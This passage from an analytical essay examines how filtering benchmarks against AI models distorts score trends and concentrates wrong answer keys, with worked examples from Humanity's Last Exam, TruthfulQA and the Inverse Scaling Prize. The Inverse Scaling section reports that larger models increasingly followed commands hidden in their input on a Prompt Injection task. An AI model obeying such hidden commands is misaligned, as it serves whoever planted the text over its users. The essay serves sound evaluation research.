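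Filtering can stretch a trend, but it can't produce correct answers. A model that scores 50% on the public set has solved about 1,250 questions, most of which four to six leading models from 2024 had all answered incorrectly. Either the newer models can do things the older ones could not, or they have seen the answers. The second explanation is possible because developers have had access to the public questions since early 2025. For the Mythos Preview run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. Those measures don't rule out exposure during training, which the private set is better suited to detect. Some of the exam's accepted answers are also wrong, as a later section discusses, so a perfect model would not score 100%.

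The organisers expected scores to rise quickly. According to Live Science, they wrote at launch that models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. This was slightly too optimistic, as the record was still 48.4% in mid-February 2026, but readers of the forecast should not have taken the first scores as a sign that such questions would stay out of reach for long.

The exam's organisers grouped the answers of six reasoning models by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in length, up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), and then fell. They took this as a sign that more reasoning helps only up to a point. The filter may have exaggerated the rise, because it removed questions the panel solved, and the panel was most likely to solve those that a model can settle quickly. The fall may also have occurred because models write most when they are stuck.

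### A filter that did not hold for stronger models

Ovcharov filtered an exam for Ukrainian judges with Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored models on both the removed and the kept questions, so his results show in more detail what happens with models stronger than the filter model. Unlike the other benchmark builders, he wanted to remove questions that a model could answer without reading them, so that the test would measure legal reasoning rather than the ability to spot a plausible option.

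One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform minor everyday transactions, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who remembers the phrase from the Civil Code can pick the right one without seeing the question. Given only the options, Haiku could often do something similar. It answered correctly 38% of the time across the whole bank, and it got 1,419 items right in all eight shuffled orders, where chance would produce fewer than one. It never answered another 3,517 correctly. Because the guessable items were so concentrated, removing them looked like a reasonable fix.

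The filtering worked for Haiku and most of the other models. Ovcharov corrected for models that favour one answer position, because option A was correct in 29% of the kept items. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time and scored 29%, apparently without using the content of the questions. For each model, he calculated the score that its position preference alone would produce and subtracted this baseline from its actual score. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, 14 scored within about 3 points of their baseline. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (26.5 points above baseline), Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.0), GPT-5.4 (10.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (8.1).

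This looks like the knee in ImageNet-A, with weaker models near the floor and a steep climb among stronger ones. But Ovcharov's scores on kept and removed items can be combined, in proportion to their numbers, to estimate what the trend looked like before filtering:

| Model | All items, question shown | All items, options only | Kept items, options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96% | 60% | 52% |
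| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 45% | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72% | 39% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| Nova Pro | 63% | 36% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 61% | 38% | 24% |
| Nova Micro | 51% | 32% | 23% |

The estimates for all items could be off by a few points, because the scores on removed items come from a sample of 200. They still show that most of the upward trend existed before filtering. GPT-5.6 led DeepSeek R1 by about 21 points on the full bank and by about 26 on the kept items, so filtering made the top of the trend only about a quarter steeper. It flattened the lower part, narrowing the gap between R1 and Nova Micro from about 7 points to fewer than 3. Haiku fell from third place to last because it was the model used to filter the items, which usually puts a model at a disadvantage.

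The filter also affected results on the normal test, where models see the question. GPT-5.6, the strongest model, scored 96% on both kept and removed items, while Haiku scored 58% on the kept items and 81% on the removed ones. Removing guessable items is meant to make a test fairer, but it also made GPT-5.6's lead over Haiku look larger, at about 38 points on the filtered benchmark compared with 31 on the full bank.

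Ovcharov checked several other explanations for GPT-5.6's success without the question. The model still averaged about 50% when he moved the correct option into each of the four positions in turn, and it scored between 46% and 52% with five wordings of the prompt. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step clearly helped when the question was visible, but made no statistically clear difference when it was hidden.

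Memorisation is harder to exclude, because the questions and answers have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, reasoning that nobody could deduce an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have been trained on some of the question bank. They were no better at answering those items from the options alone than other items, which suggests that recall did not account for their scores. He did not report this test for GPT-5.6, so the evidence about its score is indirect.

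Models that agreed with Haiku's choices more often tended to have larger drops in score from removed to kept items. Across 12 models, the correlation between agreement and drop was 0.89, but it falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku less than any other model except Llama, and had one of the smallest drops. The relationship is partly circular, because Haiku's choice is usually wrong on the kept items, so a model that answers them correctly must usually disagree with Haiku.

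Rewriting the options did not solve the problem either. When Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's score without the question fell from 39% to 17%, well below chance, so a model could exploit the new set by avoiding whatever looked right. The only questions whose answers GPT-5.6 could not infer from the options alone were a multiple-choice set in LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss law exams. Their options, such as "i and iii", only refer to numbered statements in the question. With the question hidden, both GPT-5.6 and Sonnet scored 23% on this set, close to chance.

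Ovcharov conjectures that filters built with today's models will fail against later ones in the same way. His evidence comes from one question bank and one small filter model. The correlation he found between a model's general accuracy and its success without the question depends mostly on GPT-5.6 and Sonnet, since the other models all scored near chance. He recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer questions will survive. Even if those were the strongest models available, a stronger one might still guess answers that they could not.

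## Testing a claim that larger models do worse

Filtering can even reverse a rising trend, so that the larger models of a family score lower than the smaller ones, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. Inverse scaling attracts attention because larger models usually do better at nearly everything, so a task on which they do worse may point to a fault in how they learn. But it may also just reflect the choice of questions. The two best-known sources of such results are a 2021 benchmark called TruthfulQA and a 2022 contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. In both, people tried out questions on a large model before releasing them.

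### When a filter can reverse the order of two models

Suppose a large model solves 80% of 1,000 items and a smaller model from the same family solves 60%. A builder filters against the large model and keeps the 200 items it failed. The small model solves 60 of those, or 30%. The large model, asked again, solves 30, or 15%. On the kept set the small model looks twice as good, although it solves only 540 of the 800 removed items and the large model would solve about 770. (A chart that used the large model's recorded answers would show a reversal whenever the small model solved anything at all.)

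The order reverses when the small model is right on the large model's failures more often than the large model is when it answers again. Write p for the large model's chance of solving an item and q for the small model's. The expressions for expected scores in the section on the filter model's handicap then give the condition

variance(p) − covariance(p, q) > (mean(p) − mean(q)) × (1 − mean(p))

The right side is the large model's lead times its failure rate, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The left side is high when the large model consistently fails certain items and the small model doesn't tend to fail the same ones. In the example, the variance is 0.13 and the covariance is 0.06, so the left side is 0.07. This is greater than 0.04, so the models' order reverses. With a covariance of 0.10, the small model would score 10% on the kept set and stay behind.

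A reversal cannot happen if the items have the same order of difficulty for all models, as in the first example of the previous section. The small model then solves nothing that the large one fails, and both score 0% on the kept set. If answers vary from run to run, the requirement is slightly stricter, because the large model must be at least as likely as the small one to get each item right. We should then expect its fresh answers to do at least as well on any selection of items.

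A reversal too large to be due to chance shows that the full pool contained some items on which the small model really does better. Guessing can produce such items. If a four-option item has a plausible wrong option, a weak model that picks at random is right 25% of the time, while a stronger model that usually picks the plausible wrong option may be right 5% of the time. Filtering increases the share of these items without creating any, and a reader who sees only the kept set can't tell whether such items made up 50% of the full pool or 2%.

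With more than two sizes, the shape of the trend gives some clues. Here is the same example with three more invented models:

| Model | Score on full pool | Score on kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 50% | 31% |
| Small | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 70% | 26% |
| Large (filter model, fresh answers) | 80% | 15% |
| Next generation | 90% | 55% |

Scores fall most steeply at the filter model, because no other model shares as many of its errors. After that they jump, as in the upward bends of the previous section. A filter could produce both the fall and the rise, so a rise among later models doesn't prove that an earlier fall was real.

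### TruthfulQA's two sets of questions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. As a model trained to predict web text grows, it should get better at predicting the misconceptions in that text, so in theory larger models should do worse on the benchmark. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

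Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tested each one several times on GPT-3 175B, the largest GPT-3 model. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437, which they call "filtered". They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model, and they call these "unfiltered".

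The filter was fairly lenient, since it removed only questions that the model consistently got right. The published scores also come from new answers, which the model generated by always choosing the most likely next word instead of sampling at random. But GPT-3 175B had the same prompt as during filtering, a short list of trivia questions and answers, so we should still expect a handicap.

People scored the truth of each answer from 0 to 1. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family modelled on GPT-3, the largest model's share of true answers was 17 percentage points lower than the smallest's. The best model scored 58%, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

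### The trend with and without the filtered questions

The paper gives average truth scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones. Subtracting 380 times the unfiltered average from 817 times the overall average, then dividing by 437, gives the average for the 437 filtered questions.

| GPT-3 size | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 |
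| 1.3B | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.303 |
| 6.7B | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| 175B (filter model) | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 |

From GPT-3 6.7B to GPT-3 175B, the score falls by about 7 points on the filtered questions and rises by 2.6 on the unfiltered ones. The sampling error on that rise is around 3 points, so the unfiltered trend is better described as flat at this step. On all the questions together, the score falls by only 2.7 points, with a sampling error of about 2. All the evidence that the 175B model was less truthful than the 6.7B model comes from questions that Lin and colleagues had selected by testing them on the 175B model.

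The filter can't have caused the earlier fall, however, because the decline is at least as large on questions that never went through it. Between 350M and 6.7B, the score drops by 12 points on the unfiltered questions, which is far more than sampling error, and by only 7 on the filtered ones.

The same figures also give a rough estimate of the filter model's handicap. GPT-3 175B scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. For the 13 other models in the paper, the average difference was about 2.5 points, so the handicap was somewhere around 11 points. Much of it seems to belong to the exact prompt that the team used when filtering. With five other prompts, the gap for GPT-3 175B was between 2 and 7 points. (The smallest GPT-3 had an unexplained gap of 9 points, a reminder that the two sets of questions differ in more than the filter.)

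The other families in the paper took no part in the filtering:

| Family | Sizes compared | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo/J | 125M to 6B | 0.384 to 0.287 | 0.386 to 0.238 |
| GPT-2 | 117M to 1.5B | 0.329 to 0.298 | 0.299 to 0.289 |
| UnifiedQA | 60M to 2.8B | 0.423 to 0.375 | 0.395 to 0.396 |

GPT-Neo/J's score falls with size by about 10 points on the unfiltered questions and 15 on the filtered ones. The family resembles GPT-3 closely enough that it may have shared some of GPT-3's handicap on the filtered questions, but that can't explain the fall on the unfiltered ones. Almost all of the unfiltered fall comes between the 2.7B and 6B models. GPT-2's score hardly changes. UnifiedQA, a family fine-tuned to answer questions, falls modestly on the unfiltered questions and not at all on the filtered ones, which is the opposite of what a filter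 would produce.

### Other explanations for the fall

The scoring rule also contributes to the trend. An answer counts as true if it contains nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts, as does the reply that if you smash a mirror, you smash a mirror. Small models gave many answers like these. The smallest GPT-3 was truthful 37% of the time, but only 14% of its answers were both true and informative. For GPT-3 175B, the figures were 20% and 18%, so the larger model was slightly ahead when answers had to be both. The result still matters because the larger model gave more false answers, but it doesn't show that the smaller one had more accurate information.

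Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't avoid a false answer by saying nothing. The larger models did worse there too, and GPT-Neo/J's largest model scored 12 points below its smallest. But no model did significantly better than chance, so the gap is again between a smaller model that scores near chance and a larger one that chooses wrong answers more often than chance.

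To check whether odd wording had caused the models' errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but removing the misconception. "Where did fortune cookies originate?" became a question about chocolate chip cookies, and GPT-3 175B answered only the second correctly. On these matched controls, truthfulness rose with size in every family, so the form of the questions is unlikely to explain why larger models did worse on the originals. The controls are less useful for judging the filter, because the edits also changed the fact in question. If the filter had picked out facts that GPT-3 175B happened to get wrong, the results on the controls would be much the same.

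A second test kept the facts and changed the wording. A program paraphrased the questions, the team checked and edited the results, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged the models' answers. Scores hardly changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than their smaller versions, so the failures did not depend on one phrasing. But paraphrasing does not undo any selection the filter made by content, and Lin and colleagues say that weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out than those related to form.

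The unfiltered questions may also be partly selected against GPT-3, because their writers had just spent a long time watching GPT-3 175B fail and chose questions that they expected people and models to get wrong. A cleaner test would use misconceptions that someone had listed before seeing any of the model's answers. It would also include scores, which the paper doesn't report, on the questions that Lin and colleagues discarded.

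I think larger models of that generation probably did repeat more misconceptions, and the filter probably exaggerated this for GPT-3 175B. The claim that larger models do worse applies only to questions that people wrote to provoke common falsehoods, since larger models were more truthful on ordinary questions of the same form.

### TruthfulQA's later upward trend

In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues report that multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes in three newer model families: Anthropic's early models, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. The rise was very slow. If InstructGPT's scores had continued along a straight line, a version with 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as GPT-3 175B, would have scored only 48%, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress, and noted that the line for each family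 was fitted to three points.

As the invented family showed, an upturn like this could follow either a real fall or one produced by a filter. Better evidence comes from models that Anthropic had trained to behave as if they had read a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, they showed the same fall with size as GPT-3, although nobody had used them as a filter. This suggests that the fall was real, and that training models to be honest did more to end it than making them larger did.

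*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that by January 2025 the ranking had changed, and the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, because the true and false options look different. A capable model could use the same clues, so part of the rise in scores may not reflect greater truthfulness.

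In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one true and one false option per question and recommended it over the original. The new version also contains clues to which option is true. *Judging by the Cover* describes a basic classifier that can tell the true answers from the false ones without using the question. It relies on six features of the text, including the number of words, the amount of hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

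TruthfulQA is now more useful for studying how a trend can mislead than for ranking current models. *TruthfulQA-MC*, a page from Stanford's AIMS project, has the answers of 150 older models to each of the 817 questions in the original multiple-choice version. Anyone with a list of which questions were filtered could repeat the split above for all 150 models.

### The rules of the Inverse Scaling Prize

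*Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* mentioned TruthfulQA as a possible example of inverse scaling, "at least under certain conditions", and asked for more examples. Entrants had to submit a text task on which larger models did worse. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They gave no first or second prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

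A contest like this gives people a reason to select items that a model fails. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the contest, describes no ban on doing so. Entrants had to run their examples on several sizes of GPT-3 and submit the resulting chart. According to a call on LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, they were to build a set of at least 300 examples and test it on GPT-3 or OPT, Meta's open counterpart, before submitting. Under this procedure, someone could have written 1,000 examples and sent in the 300 that GPT-3 175B failed.

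The organisers knew about the risk and relied on checks after submission. The main check was to run each entry on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not query. McKenzie and colleagues say they did this in case entrants had, deliberately or not, selected examples that fitted the quirks of one model family. An entry that showed no inverse scaling on the private models could not win.

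This check is useful but incomplete. If an entrant had filtered against GPT-3 175B, the private models would also have lost points wherever they shared its errors. The larger ones might have lost more, since Kim and colleagues found that strong models tend to agree on wrong answers more than weak ones do. A weaker version of the false trend could then have appeared in the private model families. The organisers also sent first-round entrants their results on the private models, so those entrants knew something about how the models behaved when they revised their entries for the second round.

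Reviewers therefore also asked whether the trend would reappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description. They were to reject an entry whose examples looked "over-optimized for inverse scaling", but could accept one whose trend would be weaker after rebuilding, so the criteria allowed a moderate amount of selection. Reviewers also judged whether the examples covered the whole of the described task or only a convenient part of it.

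Wrong answer keys were another concern, because larger models would almost certainly score worse than smaller ones on true-or-false questions with the labels switched. Crowd workers answered at least 50 random examples from each winning task and agreed with its labels 98% to 100% of the time.

Several of the winning tasks were generated by a simple rule, which leaves little room for picking out individual failures. NeQA takes existing science questions and inserts "not" after the word "is". Sig Figs asks models to round numbers to a given number of significant figures, and has 20,897 examples. The point in training at which accuracy fell also counts against selection. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, model families from several developers started near chance and fell below it at about the same amount of training, roughly 10^22 arithmetic operations. That is close to what OpenAI used for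 GPT-3 6.7B, and far less than the 3 × 10^23 it used for GPT-3 175B. A filter based on GPT-3 175B should have most affected that model and others like it.

However, a task can mislead even without filtering. In Modus Tollens, a test of logical deduction, the correct answer to every example is "Yes". Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%. This difference may reflect little more than which word each model preferred.

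### Which of the trends turned upward

The contest's largest models had up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again as the models grew, a pattern the researchers call U-shaped scaling. Scores kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on one. McKenzie and colleagues add some results for GPT-4 (2023).

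| Task | What the model has to do | Trend in PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | U-shaped | 100% |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | U-shaped | – |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction | U-shaped | Nearly perfect |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its error | U-shaped | – |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | U-shaped | Below chance |
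| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | U-shaped | – |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Rising | Nearly perfect |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds something new | Falling | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a pattern when told to | Falling | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | Falling | – |
| Prompt Injection | Ignore commands hidden in the input | Falling | – |

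The count of six is generous. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, as did the largest PaLM on Modus Tollens. Only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs showed what they call strong U-shaped scaling. With only four PaLM sizes, a single improvement from one size to the next can also be enough to produce a "U".

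Some weakening of the trends was likely in any case, because the organisers picked 11 of 99 entries partly for how steeply scores fell on the models they had. Regression to the mean should make a few of those falls look less steep on a new model family. It can't explain a jump like the one on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5 before reaching 100% with GPT-4.

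Wei and colleagues suggest that the U shape arises because many of these tasks contain an easier "distractor task". One NeQA question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't follow the format, so it answers at random and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but fails to account for the "not", so it wrongly answers "dog". A large enough model accounts for the "not" and answers "pigeon". Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

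On most NeQA items, the medium-sized model is less likely than the small one to be right, so NeQA meets the condition for a reversal without any filter. On a broader test where only a few questions contained a "not", the medium-sized model would do better than the small one. Filtering that test against the medium-sized model would keep many of the negated questions and could produce a set much like NeQA. But NeQA's authors say what their questions have in common, so readers can see how far the result applies.

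Trends can also turn downward. On Prompt Injection, most model families first improved as they learned to follow the examples in the prompt. With more training compute, they got worse because they also began to follow the commands hidden in the text. McKenzie and colleagues thought this task was among the most likely to keep showing inverse scaling, unless developers trained models to distinguish instructions from other input.

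The prompt mattered as much as model size. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, three of PaLM's four falling trends became U-shaped and the fourth, on Redefine, became flat. They then added step-by-step reasoning to the example on every task except Prompt Injection. Scores now rose with size on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, Redefine and NeQA, although on Redefine this was partly because the smaller models did worse than before. On Modus Tollens, all four PaLM sizes scored close to 100%.

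## Checking the filtered items for wrong labels

Unlike the examples so far, most large benchmarks contain some items whose accepted answer is wrong. A model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps a model's failures will keep nearly all of these items while removing most of the correctly labeled ones.

### How a filter concentrates errors

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 items. The filter model solves 90% of the 970 correctly labelled items, so it fails 97 of them. Assume it also fails all 30 mislabelled items because its answers don't match the key. The kept set then has 127 items, of which 30, or 24%, are mislabelled. The share is higher with a better filter model. A model that solves 98% of the correctly labelled items fails only about 19 of them, so 61% of the kept set is mislabelled.

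In general, write w for the share of the full pool with wrong keys, f for the filter model's failure rate on sound items, and m for the chance that it matches a wrong key. Then

mislabelled share of kept set = w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)f]

A model matches a wrong key when it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it, and the filter then removes the item. Even if this happens half the time, a good deal of the problem remains:

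| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Mislabelled share, no matches | Mislabelled share, half matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 291 | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 97 | 24% | 13% |
| 98% | 19 | 61% | 44% |

Filtering multiplies the ratio of wrongly labeled to sound items by (1 − m)/f, where m is the fraction of wrong keys the model matches and f is the fraction of sound items it fails. Filtering would reduce the share of wrong keys only if the model matched wrong keys more often than it solved sound items, which might happen if the keys repeated a popular misconception.

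Keeping only the items that a filter model fails several times makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, the filter model averaged 60% on 1,000 items. If 30 of those items had wrong answer keys that the model never matched, about 7% of the kept set would be mislabelled if the filter required one failure, and about 20% if it required four.

When a panel of models rejects any item that at least one of them solves, f is the share of sound items that all of them fail. Humanity's Last Exam used nearly this rule, and about 19% of the attempted questions passed the filter. If 3% of the attempted questions had wrong answer keys, and no model gave the wrong answer listed in the key, those questions would make up about 16% of the ones that went on to human review.

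### Annotator agreement and TruthfulQA's checks

Phang and colleagues found signs of this in the two inference datasets they filtered, MNLI and SNLI. Five crowd workers had labelled each validation item, and the datasets included an item only if at least three of them agreed. The stronger the filter model, the lower the average agreement on the remaining items. The number of remaining items did not fall steadily as the filter model got stronger, so smaller sets alone don't explain the trend. Whichever model was used, agreement was high on the items it removed in the first round.

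Low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Careless people might get the surviving items wrong, the items might have no clear answer, or their labels might be wrong, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. But close votes make labels unreliable. If 60% of all readers would choose one label and 40% another, a majority of five readers will choose the less popular label about 32% of the time.

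Phang and colleagues add that combining several filter models would not solve this problem, because the pattern appeared with each of them. Using several models can spread the disadvantage across model families, but all of them can still be marked wrong on an item whose answer key is wrong, so the filter would keep it.

The figures for TruthfulQA are lower. Lin and colleagues showed an outside researcher 100 random questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and asked which was true. The researcher disagreed with the answer key on 7%. A second outsider answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. They suspect some of the disagreements were the outsiders' mistakes, partly from lack of time. The second check also produced the 94% human score, so that score is too low if the answer key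 is wrong on some of those questions.

Both rates are for the whole benchmark, not just the 437 filtered questions. The filter probably didn't raise the rates much, because GPT-3 175B did poorly on the task. It scored 0.284 on the unfiltered questions, so f is probably about 0.7, which would multiply the ratio of wrong to sound items by only 1.4.

Lin and colleagues say this level of disagreement would not affect their main results, because the gaps between models are generally larger. GPT-Neo/J's 17-point fall is larger, but the 2.7-point difference between GPT-3 6.7B and GPT-3 175B is not. That difference amounts to about 22 questions, while a 7% disagreement rate implies about 57 disputed ones.

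### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A question with a wrong answer key would also have been more likely to stump the models than one with a correct key.

The organisers describe their audits in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They recruited students from top US universities to solve 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers used this round to find common faults, such as answers that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam. A second round, on 200 new questions, gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. With 200 questions, the 95%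 interval is about 11% to 21%. After release, the organisers also paid people to report errors.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, found a higher rate. It used human reviewers and AI to compare biology and chemistry answers with published literature, and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

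The organisers replied that several experts had reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions and that this review had found about 18% disagreement. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They gave examples in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question the others had doubted. They also argued that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

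Counting every question that a single reviewer rejects can overstate the number of flawed ones. If three reviewers each independently make the mistake of rejecting 5% of sound questions, about 14% of sound questions will be rejected by at least one reviewer. But even the organisers' preferred method finds a problem with almost one in five of these questions, and a literature search can't verify an answer that rests on unpublished experience.

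The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified*, in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts decided which questions were sound. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and in-house experts chose between the repairs or combined them.

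| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the exam is wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. A question could also stay uncertain because the team lacked the right expertise. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

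We can estimate the share of questions with faults that matter for scoring from the model results, which cover only questions without images. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer changed and 7.8 points overall. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation for the other six models gives 24% to 29%. Some of these changes only fixed notation, but in all five subjects the most common fault in the answers was that they were wrong.

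The corrections may be biased towards answers that models already give. Zhai and colleagues used model answers as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, but models still helped to flag questions and draft repairs. A wrong key is less likely to be noticed if models happen to match it, and a repair based on a model's answer will favour that model. Anyone using the corrected set should check which models were used to correct it. The scores don't obviously favour Alibaba's own model, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, slightly less than the average of 9.0.

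Taken together, these audits suggest that somewhere between 15% and 25% of the exam's questions have a fault that could affect a score.

### Wrong, ambiguous and hard items

A disagreement rate can combine kinds of items that need different treatment. An item has the wrong label if specialists who work through it settle on a different answer. It is ambiguous if they can defend more than one answer, or none, because the question leaves something out. If they need a long time or rare knowledge but reach the accepted answer, the item is merely hard and should stay.

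Zhai and colleagues corrected a mathematics question whose answer key was wrong. The key gave a general formula that failed when they counted small cases directly. A chemistry question had incorrect molecular masses, and no answer could satisfy its stated conditions.

A third, more debatable case concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes words and a slower target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of words the target should accept if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because small differences in how the graphics chip does the calculations can change the results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, and the exam's organisers wanted questions based on hands-on experience. I would call this item ambiguous, since the answer depends on whether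 the question is about the algorithm or its behaviour on real hardware.

The verdicts also varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of mathematics answers and 38% of biology and medicine answers invalid. They marked most engineering and humanities answers as uncertain.

### How disputed labels affect scores and rankings

Wrong keys limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. In the opening example, a perfect model would score 76% on the set filtered against the 90% model and 39% on the set filtered against the 98% model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a perfect model would score about 85% if all of the 15.4% disagreement came from wrong keys that it never matched. The organisers expect models to reach such a "noise ceiling", and plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling for when they do. Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7%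 with tools would be about three-quarters of that 85% maximum.

A score well above the ceiling would be a warning sign, because a model would have to reproduce wrong answers to reach it. The most likely way to do that consistently is to have seen the answer key.

Wrong keys can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model P solves 60 of the 97 sound items in the opening example and model Q solves 50. P matches none of the 30 wrong keys. Q matches 12, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty textbook as the people who wrote those keys. Q then scores 62 out of 127, ahead of P's 60.

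Wrong labels can even make a strong model score below random guessing. On a filtered set of 49 four-option items, 19 labelled correctly and 30 mislabelled, random guessing earns 25% on average. A strong model that solves 10 of the correctly labelled items and gives the true answer to all 30 mislabelled ones gets credit only for the 10, so it scores 20%. Anyone who finds larger models doing worse on a filtered benchmark should therefore check the answer key first.

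The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed the gaps between models more than their order. All seven models in Zhai and colleagues' table kept their places on the full set, apart from a tie that the corrections broke, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 to 4.9 points. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first:

| Model | Original version | Corrected version |
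|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% |

There are only about 560 of these questions, so GPT-5.2's leads of 2.3 and 3.6 points could be due to chance. The general rise of 30 points or more is much too large to be chance, though using the models in the repairs may explain some of it.

### How to audit a sample of kept items

The sample has to come from the items kept after filtering. In the opening example, a random sample of 200 items from the full pool would include about six wrong answer keys, which looks harmless, but a sample of only 25 kept items would include about as many.

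A workable procedure, which borrows from both the organisers' audits and *HLE-Verified*, is as follows:

1. Draw kept items at random. If the removed items are available, mix in some of those to measure how far the filter concentrated errors.
2. Have two specialists solve each item without seeing the key, any model's answer or whether the filter kept it. They also note anything missing from the question.
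3. Accept the item if both reach the key and neither finds a fault. Otherwise, show them the key and its worked solution, and let the item's author reply.
4. Ask a third specialist to classify the disputed item as wrong, ambiguous, sound but hard, or unresolved.
5. Publish the rate for each class, along with the share of items that at least one specialist first disputed.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. If the expected share of faulty items is s and the acceptable margin of error is h, a 95% interval needs about

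n = 3.84 × s(1 − s) / h²

| Expected share of faulty items | Sample for ±5 points | Sample for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 |
| 15% | 196 | 544 |
| 25% | 288 | 800 |

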